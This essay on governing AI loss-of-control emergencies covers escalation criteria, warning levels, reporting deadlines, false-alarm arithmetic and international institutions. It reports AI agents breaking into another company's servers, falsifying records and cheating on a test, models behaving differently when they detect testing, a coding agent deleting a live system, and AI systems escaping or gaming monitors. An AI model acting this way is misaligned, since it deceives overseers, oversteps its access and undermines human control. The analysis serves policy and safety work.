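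Somani and colleagues found no clear threshold for an emergency response in 2025 and mostly proposed ways to improve the flow of information. Developers would write and rehearse escalation procedures. Governments would consider mandatory incident reports and give employees protected channels for disclosing information their company had withheld. These channels matter because detection still relied on developers' own tests and monitoring, which outsiders rarely checked.

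Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, offer an actual decision procedure. Its eight criteria work roughly like this:

1. Check that an AI system helped to cause the incident and that the incident is in scope. Military use, for example, is not.
2. Escalate at once if a model has given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, if somebody has stolen a highly dangerous model, or if a system has evaded its developer's control.
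3. Otherwise, decide whether the incident stands alone or belongs to a pattern of related ones.
4. Rate the harm on a five-level scale, and escalate if it is severe enough.
5. If it is not, check whether the incident could spread across borders or do irreversible harm in another country.
6. Send an alert about a near miss if it exposes a weakness that other developers may share.

Step 2 matters most for loss of control because it does not require waiting for harm. Gomez and Machado note in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* that a developer who sees a model being stolen is unlikely to see the harm the model later causes. However, the procedure ends at "escalate" and does not specify which institution would receive the case.

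Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, adapt a method that intelligence agencies use to warn of attacks. The three authors work at IST, the think tank that ran the loss-of-control simulation. They track seven kinds of behaviour, including deception, resistance to shutdown and unauthorised acquisition of resources. The warning level depends on where these appear:

- Level 0: nowhere
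- Level 1: only in research or controlled tests
- Level 2: in isolated incidents involving deployed systems, or in several studies that agree
- Level 3: in a consistent pattern across deployments
- Level 4: in widespread incidents, with concealment or measurable harm
- Level 5: at large scale, after controls have failed and corrections no longer work

The step from Level 3 to Level 4 is important because people can still reverse the situation at Level 3 but may start to lose that ability at Level 4, as Verma explains in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026). An official whose powers began at Level 4 would probably act too late, so some authority would have to start at Level 2 or 3. The scale does not assign powers at any level.

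The levels can also be hard to apply. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were running in a test, which suggests Level 1, but they broke into another company's servers and falsified some of their records, which fits parts of Level 4. Officials acting in good faith could disagree for a long time about which level applies.

Washington and Beijing could agree more easily on thresholds based on harm. According to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025), a threshold of dozens of deaths or billions of dollars of damage would be consistent with both the top tier of China's natural-disaster plan and California's definition of catastrophic risk. But by the time an AI system had caused that much harm, much of the time to act might have passed.

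### Who may act

Gruetzemacher is more specific about authority. For accidental loss of control, such as AI systems reacting to each other faster than people can follow, he recommends circuit breakers, which interrupt activity automatically and reset easily. American stock exchanges have circuit breakers that normally stop trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% in a day. For a system that deliberately resists people, he recommends escalating measures, each needing approval from a higher level than the last.

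He also sorts responses into three classes. Class 0 measures affect at most one data centre, and the developer can often take them alone. Class 1 measures shut down computing clusters or parts of networks more widely, and require national authorities and coordination between countries. Class 2 measures shut down power and other critical infrastructure and could harm billions of people, so they need very strong evidence and the highest political approval. Gruetzemacher generally opposes automating Class 2 because a false alarm would be so destructive. He makes an exception for extreme cases where people have lost the ability to respond, and suggests that operators who cannot be reached may need standing instructions to act without further orders.

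The weakness is that someone has to know whether the loss of control is accidental or hostile before choosing between the two methods. The July agents, for example, looked hostile but were trying to cheat on a test. A safer design would make the first small step automatic in both cases and leave the diagnosis for later.

*The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance* notes that no international body is responsible for coordinating responses to AI incidents. Global Biz Outlook's *The World Is Not Ready for an AI Emergency* proposes a coordinator anchored in the United Nations. Governments would agree on triggers and a severity scale, and each would keep a contact on duty around the clock. The coordinator could bring governments, technical experts and police together at short notice, even if AI involvement were only suspected. Acting on suspicion would save much of the time that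 attribution takes. But the coordinator could only convene people, and governments would still have to order any measures under their own emergency laws.

The legal scholar Jon Truby wants the UN to back a stronger plan that includes agreed shutdown measures and a single authorised channel for communication and containment, as summarised in the NUS Centre for International Law's *We Need a Plan for When Superintelligent AI Breaks Loose*. A single channel would prevent governments from issuing contradictory instructions, but it would also give an attacker one obvious target.

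The UN has no suitable office today. Its new AI panel has a scientific rather than regulatory role, according to UN News (2026). Supporters of international coordination also disagree about whether the UN should be in charge. In July 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed a US-led forum of governments and independent experts. NUS's *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action* criticizes his plan for not mentioning the UN, and calls for a global agency instead.

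### Legal deadlines and the time available

Some reporting rules already have legal force, or soon will. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and its voluntary code of practice sets deadlines in days. California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days after discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services, according to the statute as published by Counsel Stack. If they find an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an authority such as the police. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027 according to the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026), gives developers 72 hours.

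The last column of the table applies these limits to the worked example, in which detection takes 20 hours and the action window closes after 48. It assumes that the limits run from detection and that the developer uses all the time allowed.

| Rule | Deadline | Latest report, in hours after the first dangerous act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SB 53, imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 44 |
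| EU code, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 68 |
| RAISE Act, critical safety incident | 72 hours | 92 |
| EU code, serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | 140 |
| EU code, death | 10 days | 260 |
| SB 53, other critical safety incidents | 15 days | 380 |

Only the 24-hour rule requires a report before the window closes. That would leave four hours for a decision and its execution, which take 36 hours in the example. The EU code's five-day limit also applies when a model copies itself out of its developer's systems. This may be the clearest sign of an escape, yet the developer has more than twice as long to report it as it has for disrupted infrastructure.

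The starting point of a reporting deadline matters as much as its length. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reported that New York would require a report once a company reasonably believed an incident had occurred. Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* counts the 72 hours from when the company determines that one occurred. A company that spent a week investigating could miss the deadline under the first reading and meet it under the second.

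SB 53 has a bigger gap because it treats loss of control as a critical safety incident only if somebody dies or is injured, although it separately covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls. Nobody was hurt in the attack on Hugging Face, so it would not have qualified as loss of control.

These laws partly cover the warning window. California requires large developers to send the state a summary, by default every three months, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. New York will require summaries too. But a summary that arrived three months after full automation, like the late report in the worked example of a software explosion, would be of little use in a four-month takeoff, though it would still help in one lasting a year.

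The reports are also designed for a regulator rather than for emergency responders. New York State Senate's *Reporting* (2026) lists the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use. It omits the affected machines and how to recognise the system, the information that would save another government the most time. California's office may pass a report to the federal government but does not have to. It must report to the legislature every year, starting in January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*.

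Reporting deadlines are maximums, and a frightened company would probably call someone much sooner. Legislators could also cut the deadline for the first report to an hour if they asked for only a few facts and allowed later corrections, but that would produce many more false alarms.

### How many alarms would be real

A trigger for a rare event can be very accurate and still be wrong nearly every time it goes off. Bayes' rule gives the chance that an alarm is real:

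P(real | alarm) = *s* × *p* ÷ [*s* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*)]

Here *p* is the chance that an emergency is under way at any given check, *s* is the chance that the detector catches a real emergency (its sensitivity), and *f* is the chance that it raises an alarm when nothing is wrong.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a real emergency happens once in 20 years and that monitors make 10,000 checks a year. Then *p* is 1 in 200,000. Suppose also that the detector catches 99% of real emergencies and gives a false alarm on one in 1,000 ordinary checks. Over 20 years it would produce about 200 false alarms and one real one, so the chance that any given alarm is real is about 0.5%. Duty officers could learn to dismiss every alarm without looking, because they would be right more than 99% of the time, and they would then miss the real emergency.

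A second signal helps a lot if its mistakes are independent of the first detector's. The assumptions in the table are that officials consult it only after an alarm, and that it confirms 90% of real emergencies and 1% of false alarms. The table also adds a third signal of the same quality.

| Signals required | False alarms in 20 years | Chance of catching the real event | Share of alarms that are real |
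| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One | 200 | 99% | 0.5% |
| Two, independent | 2 | 89% | 31% |
| Three, independent | 0.02 | 80% | 98% |
| Two, but the second repeats one false alarm in five | 40 | 89% | 2% |

Requiring two signals removes 99% of false alarms but raises the chance of missing a real emergency from 1% to 11%. Checking the second signal also takes time, which may be scarce.

The last row is the most worrying because, if both signals come from the same company's logs, an unusual but harmless test could easily set off both. In *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) propose an international monitoring service, independent of the developers, that would use sources such as conversations published by users, public records of internet infrastructure and traffic to the cloud companies that run AI models. They interviewed 14 specialists and judged such monitoring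 partly feasible now, but concluded that open sources alone cannot detect loss of control in real time or with high confidence. Some of the best evidence is private, so the monitors might need prior access to cloud providers' data to confirm a company's warning.

Even with good data, a confirmed event can be hard to classify. Bollinger and colleagues describe an Amazon Web Services coding agent that was asked to fix a routine bug in December 2025. It decided to delete and rebuild the live system, which caused a 13-hour outage. The agent was working as designed, so a monitor should have reported the event as a disruption rather than an escape.

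The result also depends heavily on *p*, which nobody knows. If real emergencies came every two years instead of every 20, an alarm backed by two independent signals would be about 82% likely to be real, instead of 31%. The same evidence should therefore count for more once a fast takeoff appears to be under way. IST's warning levels may be best used for this adjustment. They are too loose to trigger a shutdown, but governments could agree to accept weaker evidence at Level 3 than at Level 1.

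### Matching the response to the evidence

Under the earlier rule for choosing between acting and waiting, one signal justifies a measure only if the harm from using it needlessly is less than about 1/200 of its benefit in a real emergency. With two signals, the harm can be up to a little under half the benefit, and with three, up to about 40 times the benefit.

So a single signal could justify telling other governments, saving records and calling in staff. Under the invented numbers, officials would do this needlessly ten times a year, which is tolerable. Two signals could justify pausing work at one site for a few hours, with about one needless pause every ten years. Only three signals would justify a large shutdown across several countries, with about one needless shutdown every thousand years. That last figure assumes the signals are perfectly independent, so the real risk would be much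 higher.

Graded responses also make it less risky to demand strong evidence. Requiring three signals misses a fifth of real emergencies, but 99% of them still trigger a notification, and 89% lead at least to a pause.

A pause can lengthen the action window. If an official can stop one cluster for 12 hours after two signals, investigators can look for the third while the system is idle. This works only while the system is confined to that cluster. If copies are already running elsewhere, the pause may only warn the system that people have noticed it.

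### Authority, review and expiry

The developer can act fastest on its own machines but has a commercial interest in waiting. A national official can override the developer, but acting quickly can easily lead to a mistake, as it did in June 2026, when an American order took down two models on weak evidence. An international official would be less tempted to favour one country's companies but has no legal power over a data centre and would learn of the problem last.

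In a more realistic design, the developer would have to make the first pause, a national official could order it if the developer refused, and an international office would check whether the agreed conditions had been met. The check could take place during the pause, so it would not cause a delay. The office would have little formal power, but a government could no longer declare on its own that its trigger had been met.

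The power to halt an AI company needs some check of this kind because it is easy to abuse. A president could use it against a firm that criticised him or competed with a friend's. A security service could use an "emergency" to get inside a foreign company's systems. The official should have to record the evidence before acting unless minutes matter, and an independent reviewer should examine every use afterwards. Compensation for needless shutdowns would also help, partly by giving companies less reason to resist a legitimate order. Full publicity isn't realistic. California already restricts reports about internally used models to staff with a specific need to know, which protects trade secrets and safety-critical details but leaves outsiders less able to judge the official's decision.

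An expiry date is the usual protection against emergency powers that last too long, but it does little if the person who holds the powers can extend them alone. Under Britain's Civil Contingencies Act 2004, emergency regulations lapse within seven days of reaching Parliament unless both houses approve them, and after 30 days in any case, though ministers can make new ones. In the United States, a national emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it, and presidents have renewed the one declared over Iran in 1979 for more than four decades.

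For AI, a duty officer's pause might last 12 hours, after which ministers would have to approve any extension and give reasons. But Gruetzemacher argues persuasively that in hostile cases, measures should stay in place until officials have verified that the threat is gone, because a hidden system could wait for them to expire. Both rules can apply, depending on the evidence. A pause ordered on suspicion should end unless somebody justifies keeping it, but once an escape is confirmed, the restrictions should continue until somebody justifies lifting them.

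If one person can override a pause, an intruder, a blackmailer or the AI system itself needs to deceive or coerce only that person. But a mistaken shutdown could continue for weeks if ten governments must agree to end it. Requiring two officials from different institutions to agree seems a reasonable compromise for a short pause, but no published evidence shows what number works best.

### Avoiding or provoking the trigger

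The false-alarm arithmetic assumes that errors happen by chance, but a capable AI system might learn what sets off an alarm and stay just below that threshold. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues cite controlled experiments in which models behaved differently when they could tell they were being tested. A detector with 99% sensitivity in trials could therefore do much worse against a system that recognised the trial. The pattern rule that Gomez and colleagues propose gives some protection because it counts small incidents with a common cause together, but it works only if companies share their reports.

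An AI system, or a person using one, could also trigger false alarms on purpose. After several unnecessary shutdowns, officials would probably raise the threshold or switch the trigger off. A false alarm could shut down a competitor or take defensive AI systems offline just before a real attack. The more powerful the automatic response, the more an attacker gains from setting it off. This is another reason to limit fully automatic responses to warnings and short, local pauses.

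A predictable trigger can bring on the event it was meant to prevent. In January 2016 China introduced a rule that stopped stock trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. The rule closed the market twice in its first four trading days, and regulators then suspended it. Many observers thought investors had rushed to sell before they were locked in. An AI system that expected a pause might likewise act earlier, and a company close to a capability threshold might hurry to finish a training run. Governments could make this harder by keeping the exact thresholds secret, but other states would then struggle to tell whether an alarm was genuine.

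### Why states resist binding themselves

A government that accepts a trigger gives up some control over a future decision whose circumstances it cannot foresee. Even with only two false alarms in 20 years, either could come in the week when the country's leading company was about to overtake a foreign rival. The government would also have to trust that the rival had paused. If it could not check this within hours, it would have a strong reason to delay its own pause, and so would the rival.

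Domestic law is another obstacle. An American president probably could not give an international official the power to close a private data centre without new legislation, and Congress would want to know who had appointed the official and how to remove them. China's leaders would also be unwilling to let a foreigner decide when a strategic project must stop. Both governments might accept a duty to notify, or to consult within an hour, because they would still make the final decision.

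States could also keep a stronger agreement in draft, which Chatham House calls the "off-the-shelf" approach, but even a signed agreement can fail. In 1946 the United States agreed in advance to let the International Court of Justice hear certain disputes against it, and promised six months' notice before ending the arrangement. In April 1984, three days before Nicaragua brought its case, the United States announced that it was excluding disputes with Central American states, effective immediately. The court held it to the notice period and heard the case. The United States then stopped taking part, ended its general acceptance of the court's authority and never paid Nicaragua compensation.

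A notice period in an AI agreement would similarly stop a government from legally withdrawing during a crisis. It would also give other governments months to plan before a trigger lapsed. But it could not make a government switch off its own data centres, so the trigger would be most reliable for measures that each state would still want to take when it was activated.

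## What slow institutions can contribute before a takeoff begins

Triggers and delegated powers require governments to bind themselves, but other preparations require less commitment. A body that needs a year to reach an agreement can use that year to decide what counts as an incident, who answers the phone at night, and which text its members would sign. Each of these decisions could save hours in a later crisis.

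The table applies this to the worked example, in which the full response takes 92 hours and the action window lasts 48. Both the savings and the original times are invented.

| Preparation | Step it shortens | Hours before | Hours after | Full response if only this changes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shared tests and traceable AI agents | Attribute | 30 | 12 | 74 |
| Named contacts | Notify | 6 | 1 | 87 |
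| Draft agreements and prior consent | Decide | 24 | 8 | 76 |
| Shutdown tools, built and tested | Execute | 12 | 6 | 86 |
| All four | | 72 | 27 | 47 |

No single measure brings the response within the window, but all four together do, with one hour to spare. If the window were 24 hours, the response would be too slow even with all four. A slow body could therefore decide the outcome of a crisis that a somewhat faster response could contain, but it would make little difference to an attack that takes only a few hours.

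### Recognising the system

Shared definitions save time mainly by preventing arguments. In RAND Europe's exercises, officials with no agreed threshold spent time debating whether they faced a national crisis. But identifying whose system is responsible requires evidence that investigators can compare, such as the OpenAI server name that Hugging Face found and the Hugging Face credentials that OpenAI found.

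Researchers from rival countries already agree on some of what would help. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026) drew on more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and Huawei. It proposes that every AI agent have a traceable identity and leave records that others can audit. An escaped system might remove its identifier, but investigators would have far fewer suspects if all legitimate agents carried one. However, the contributors took part as individuals, and their research agenda does not commit any government or company to using identifiers.

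Common tests could also prevent mistakes like the American order of June 2026. With standard test results, officials could have checked on the first day whether less capable models had the same ability.

### Someone to call

*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the London policy institute Chatham House, examines the May 2017 attack by WannaCry, a ransomware program that locked victims' files and demanded payment. It infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day and disrupted about a third of the trusts that run England's public hospitals. Some trusts switched off their systems because central advice had not reached them early enough.

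During the WannaCry attack, companies and Britain's new National Cyber Security Centre shared information informally, and Wilkinson and colleagues think these personal connections may have sped up the response. This supports the case for named contacts, which cost very little. But an independent researcher stopped the spread that evening by buying a web address that the program checked before running. He didn't need a contact list or to know who had launched the attack, which governments publicly blamed on North Korea months later.

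Contacts are also useful only where someone can act on the message. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, says high-income countries have 500 incident response teams and low-income countries have six, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). A UN directory of emergency numbers would list very few for the poorest countries.

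### Agreements drafted in advance

An "off-the-shelf" agreement is a text that governments negotiate in calm conditions and adopt when a crisis makes adoption politically possible. Wilkinson and colleagues set three requirements. Governments must settle the scope, main duties and language in advance. The text should consist of modules, so that governments can use only the parts that fit the crisis. Enforcement should rely on existing bodies.

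One example is the Kigali Amendment of 2016, which phases down a group of greenhouse gases used in refrigeration. An American-led draft had been ready for years before enough governments supported it. The case shows that a draft prepared early can still be used when the politics change, but it provides little evidence about emergencies. Nobody needed the amendment within hours, and it took effect only in January 2019.

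A draft Security Council resolution would suit an emergency better than a draft treaty, because the Council can adopt a text within a day and no parliament has to ratify it. Wording agreed in advance might have saved much of the time the United States and China spent arguing over the COVID-19 resolution in 2020, if neither country had reopened that wording.

Wilkinson and colleagues also suggest leaving the hardest questions, including enforcement, burden-sharing and limits on sovereignty, until governments approve the text. That would make drafting easier, but governments would then have to argue about these questions during the emergency. Article 43 of the UN Charter similarly left the terms for supplying troops to later agreements, and the Security Council never got the troops. A narrower text with those questions settled would save more time. For example, each state could agree to isolate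 a named server for 12 hours when another state asks.

International organisations can also write some emergency procedures for themselves. Wilkinson and colleagues propose that the UN's digital technology office draft protocols for cross-border AI incidents, and that the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, extend its crisis arrangements to shocks caused by AI. Neither step needs a treaty, so both look more achievable than most alternatives.

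### What three past crises can prove

Wilkinson and colleagues base their advice on WannaCry, the financial crisis of 2007–08 and COVID-19. They chose these cases to cover different levels of global impact and different styles of response, used published material and expert interviews, and do not claim to have made a comprehensive audit. They conclude that the financial response succeeded because four conditions held:

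- the harm hit the major powers alike
- capable institutions already existed
- experts understood what was happening
- a few officials had the authority to act

Wilkinson and colleagues say the COVID-19 response failed to meet these conditions. But if one case meets every condition and the other meets none, comparing them can't show which condition mattered. The researchers also knew the outcomes before they identified the conditions. And they count the pandemic as a case without institutional foundations because WHO, though more than 70 years old when COVID-19 appeared, was weak and could not enforce its advice. That description is fair, but if institutions count only when they are strong enough to succeed, the cases can't test whether having one helps.

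Regulators agreed on Basel III, the bank capital rules that followed the financial crisis, 27 months after Lehman Brothers failed. After a loss of control in a fast AI takeoff, governments might have no opportunity to write better rules.

Wilkinson and colleagues find that crises lead to the least cooperation when people dispute the origin, distrust the experts and can blame somebody in particular. If an AI system escaped from an American or Chinese company, people would probably dispute its origin and have somebody in particular to blame, which makes COVID-19 a closer parallel than the financial crisis.

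### Slowing the takeoff or making it visible

Limits on AI development could delay dangerous capabilities, and the inspections that enforce them could help governments detect a takeoff sooner. Both would leave more time to respond.

American officials estimated that the limits in the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran raised the time Iran would need to produce enough material for one bomb from two or three months to about a year. Negotiations had taken about 20 months, so a slow process gained roughly nine months of warning. But the United States left the deal in 2018, Iran later exceeded the limits, and in early 2023 a senior Pentagon official put the time at about 12 days.

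An AI agreement could require an outside review before a company lets a more capable system take over its research. In the earlier example of a software takeoff, five doublings in efficiency took 5.6 months when the return to research was 2. A one-month review before each doubling would extend this to 10.6 months and give outsiders five chances to see what was happening.

Algorithms are much harder to inspect than centrifuges, though. Agreed limits could gain far more time than any of the procedures in the table, but they depend almost entirely on the US and Chinese governments.

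### What exists so far

The UN General Assembly created its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025, and the panel published its first thematic brief, on AI agents, on 21 September 2026. According to Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026), the panel found that basic cybersecurity had been neglected before the attack on Hugging Face. It also found that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals and knowingly break safety instructions. Bengio said loss of control could follow when a system has a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allows it. Responders could use these conditions as a shared checklist in a crisis, when they can change the environment faster than the system's goals.

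The brief appeared 62 days after OpenAI's first public statement on the attack. That is much too slow for emergency advice, but the brief gave governments a shared account two days before the Security Council met on AI.

National AI safety and security institutes can work faster because they test models themselves. The United States, Britain, the European Union, Singapore and six other members set up a network of these institutes in November 2024. Chatham House considers the network the most viable host for cross-border rapid-response teams, which would start with countries that already share intelligence. The institutes have run joint tests and have agreements with leading companies, but governments would have to extend the institutes' role from research to crisis response.

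Norway and Finland launched a political appeal on 21 September, with leaders from 18 other countries and the European Commission. In *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), they call for shared reporting of serious incidents and ask UN members to explore an institution that could convene states "when capability thresholds are crossed". This is the appeal's most useful idea because states could meet in the warning window, before any harm. But the appeal sets no thresholds and creates no agency (Hindustan Times, *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*, 2026). By 20 November, 32 states had signed it.

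France followed on 9 November with the Paris Call, in which companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft promised shutdown mechanisms for their models. If these work, they could reduce the time needed to carry out a shutdown. The French presidency's announcement included no timetable or penalties, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026).

The UN and Barbados then held a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown on 23 November. Guterres asked governments to develop, within a year, a framework for managing AI risks, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) reports that the framework would include common approaches to testing, basic transparency and independent evaluation of advanced models. Guterres also wants comparable assessments and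 common terminology, according to WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026). These would help with attribution. Gill had said before the summit that countries could use the framework to build their own safety systems, and that it would not be a treaty or regulation.

Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, has proposed that governments buying access to a model should be able to cut it off in an emergency, as a condition of the sale. Barbados could then disconnect without waiting for anyone's permission, although the system would keep running elsewhere.

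The two countries with the most frontier AI compute have given these efforts little joint support.

| Effort | United States | China |
| --- | --- | --- |
| UN scientific panel | Voted against appointing its members in February 2026 | Voted in favour |
| Network of AI institutes | Founding member | Not a founding member |
| Singapore Consensus | Company staff and academics, as individuals | Company staff and academics, as individuals |
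| Norwegian-Finnish call | Did not sign at launch | Did not sign at launch |
| Paris Call | Companies signed; no known government signature | No known government signature |
| Bridgetown summit | Planned to send a senior diplomat; no known commitment | Experts expected; no known commitment |

Berliner Zeitung reports that Gill and Renata Dwan of the Simon Institute, a think tank, noted that both countries stayed out of earlier key safety initiatives. Both did sign the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks in 2023, so they are willing to endorse general principles together. Their planned incident channel is still the only one of these efforts that both governments have agreed to build for emergencies.

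Even without the two largest powers, the countries that signed the Norwegian-Finnish call could agree now to pass on warnings and isolate suspect servers at each other's request. Ireland, the Netherlands, Germany and Singapore all host many data centres, so such an agreement would shorten the part of the response that the two largest powers can't complete alone.

### Stale plans and false reassurance

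Preparation for AI emergencies can go out of date quickly. Bengio and colleagues revised the Singapore Consensus after a year, adding a fourth main research area and a separate report on AI agents. Officials change too, and Guterres will leave office about five weeks after making his request. Regular drills and a fixed review date would help with both problems. A duty to answer a warning within an hour would last longer than a list of dangerous model behaviours, which may need constant revision, because the duty doesn't depend on how the model works.

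False reassurance is harder to detect, because an untested plan can look just like one that works. Britain's National Audit Office found that the health department had a plan for a cyberattack before WannaCry but had not tested it with local hospitals. In October 2019 the Global Health Security Index ranked the United States and Britain the two countries best prepared for an epidemic, and both then had very high death rates from COVID-19.

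After adjusting for age and unreported deaths, Ledesma and colleagues found in 2023 that countries with higher scores on the index generally did have lower excess mortality, with the United States as an exception. Preparation can therefore help on average and still make a particular government overconfident. The danger is greatest if leaders treat signing an agreement as protection and put off harder measures. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the French safety group CeSIA says the Paris Call lacks teeth. There would be more reason to trust a promise to build shutdown mechanisms if outsiders could watch a company use one.

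Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the Berlin campaign group AlgorithmWatch, thinks the effort to reach a global agreement is misdirected. He argues that it would take years, while the EU and the United States could already act against companies under existing laws on AI and computer intrusion, according to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*. He is right that national authorities have powers the UN lacks. Poor countries with almost no incident response teams might also gain more from hiring engineers than from sending diplomats to summits.

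But countries can't solve some problems alone. A well-staffed team in Nairobi still needs somebody at an American company to tell it which addresses to block. International work is easiest to defend where it provides such contacts or pays for local teams. Guterres hopes to raise about $3 billion for an AI capacity fund, but no donor has been named.

### Whether governments can build faster

An essay in IPS Journal, probably by Gabriela Ramos, responds to the complaint that international work always finishes too late by arguing that governments "know how to move quickly when they want". The available text has no byline, but the writer describes serving as OECD chief of staff and G20 sherpa, and working with the economist Mariana Mazzucato on who is in charge when AI goes wrong, which matches Ramos.

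The essay's main example is the International Energy Agency, which governments founded in November 1974, 13 months after the Arab oil embargo began. Governments have responded faster to other crises. They created the Financial Stability Board less than seven months after Lehman Brothers failed, and adopted the nuclear notification convention five months after Chernobyl. Both built on existing organisations, which supports starting with the UN panel or the network of institutes instead of a new agency.

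In the worked example of a software takeoff, governments had four to 15 months to act after AI research became fully automated. An institution built in five to seven months could be ready in the slower versions, but one that took 13 months would be ready only in the slowest. Governments would also have to start at the first sign of automation, whereas the energy agency, the stability board and the nuclear convention were all created after a visible disaster.

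The essay proposes giving a new AI body an emergency mechanism and an independent technical arm. The technical arm could adopt the "consensus minus one" rule that members of the OECD's anti-bribery convention use to approve country assessments. Neither the United States nor China could then block a finding alone, though they could block one together.

The attack on Hugging Face became public on 16 July 2026. In late November, governments had a request to develop a non-binding framework by November 2027. If they had moved as fast as they did after Chernobyl, they would have had a treaty on reporting AI incidents by mid-December.
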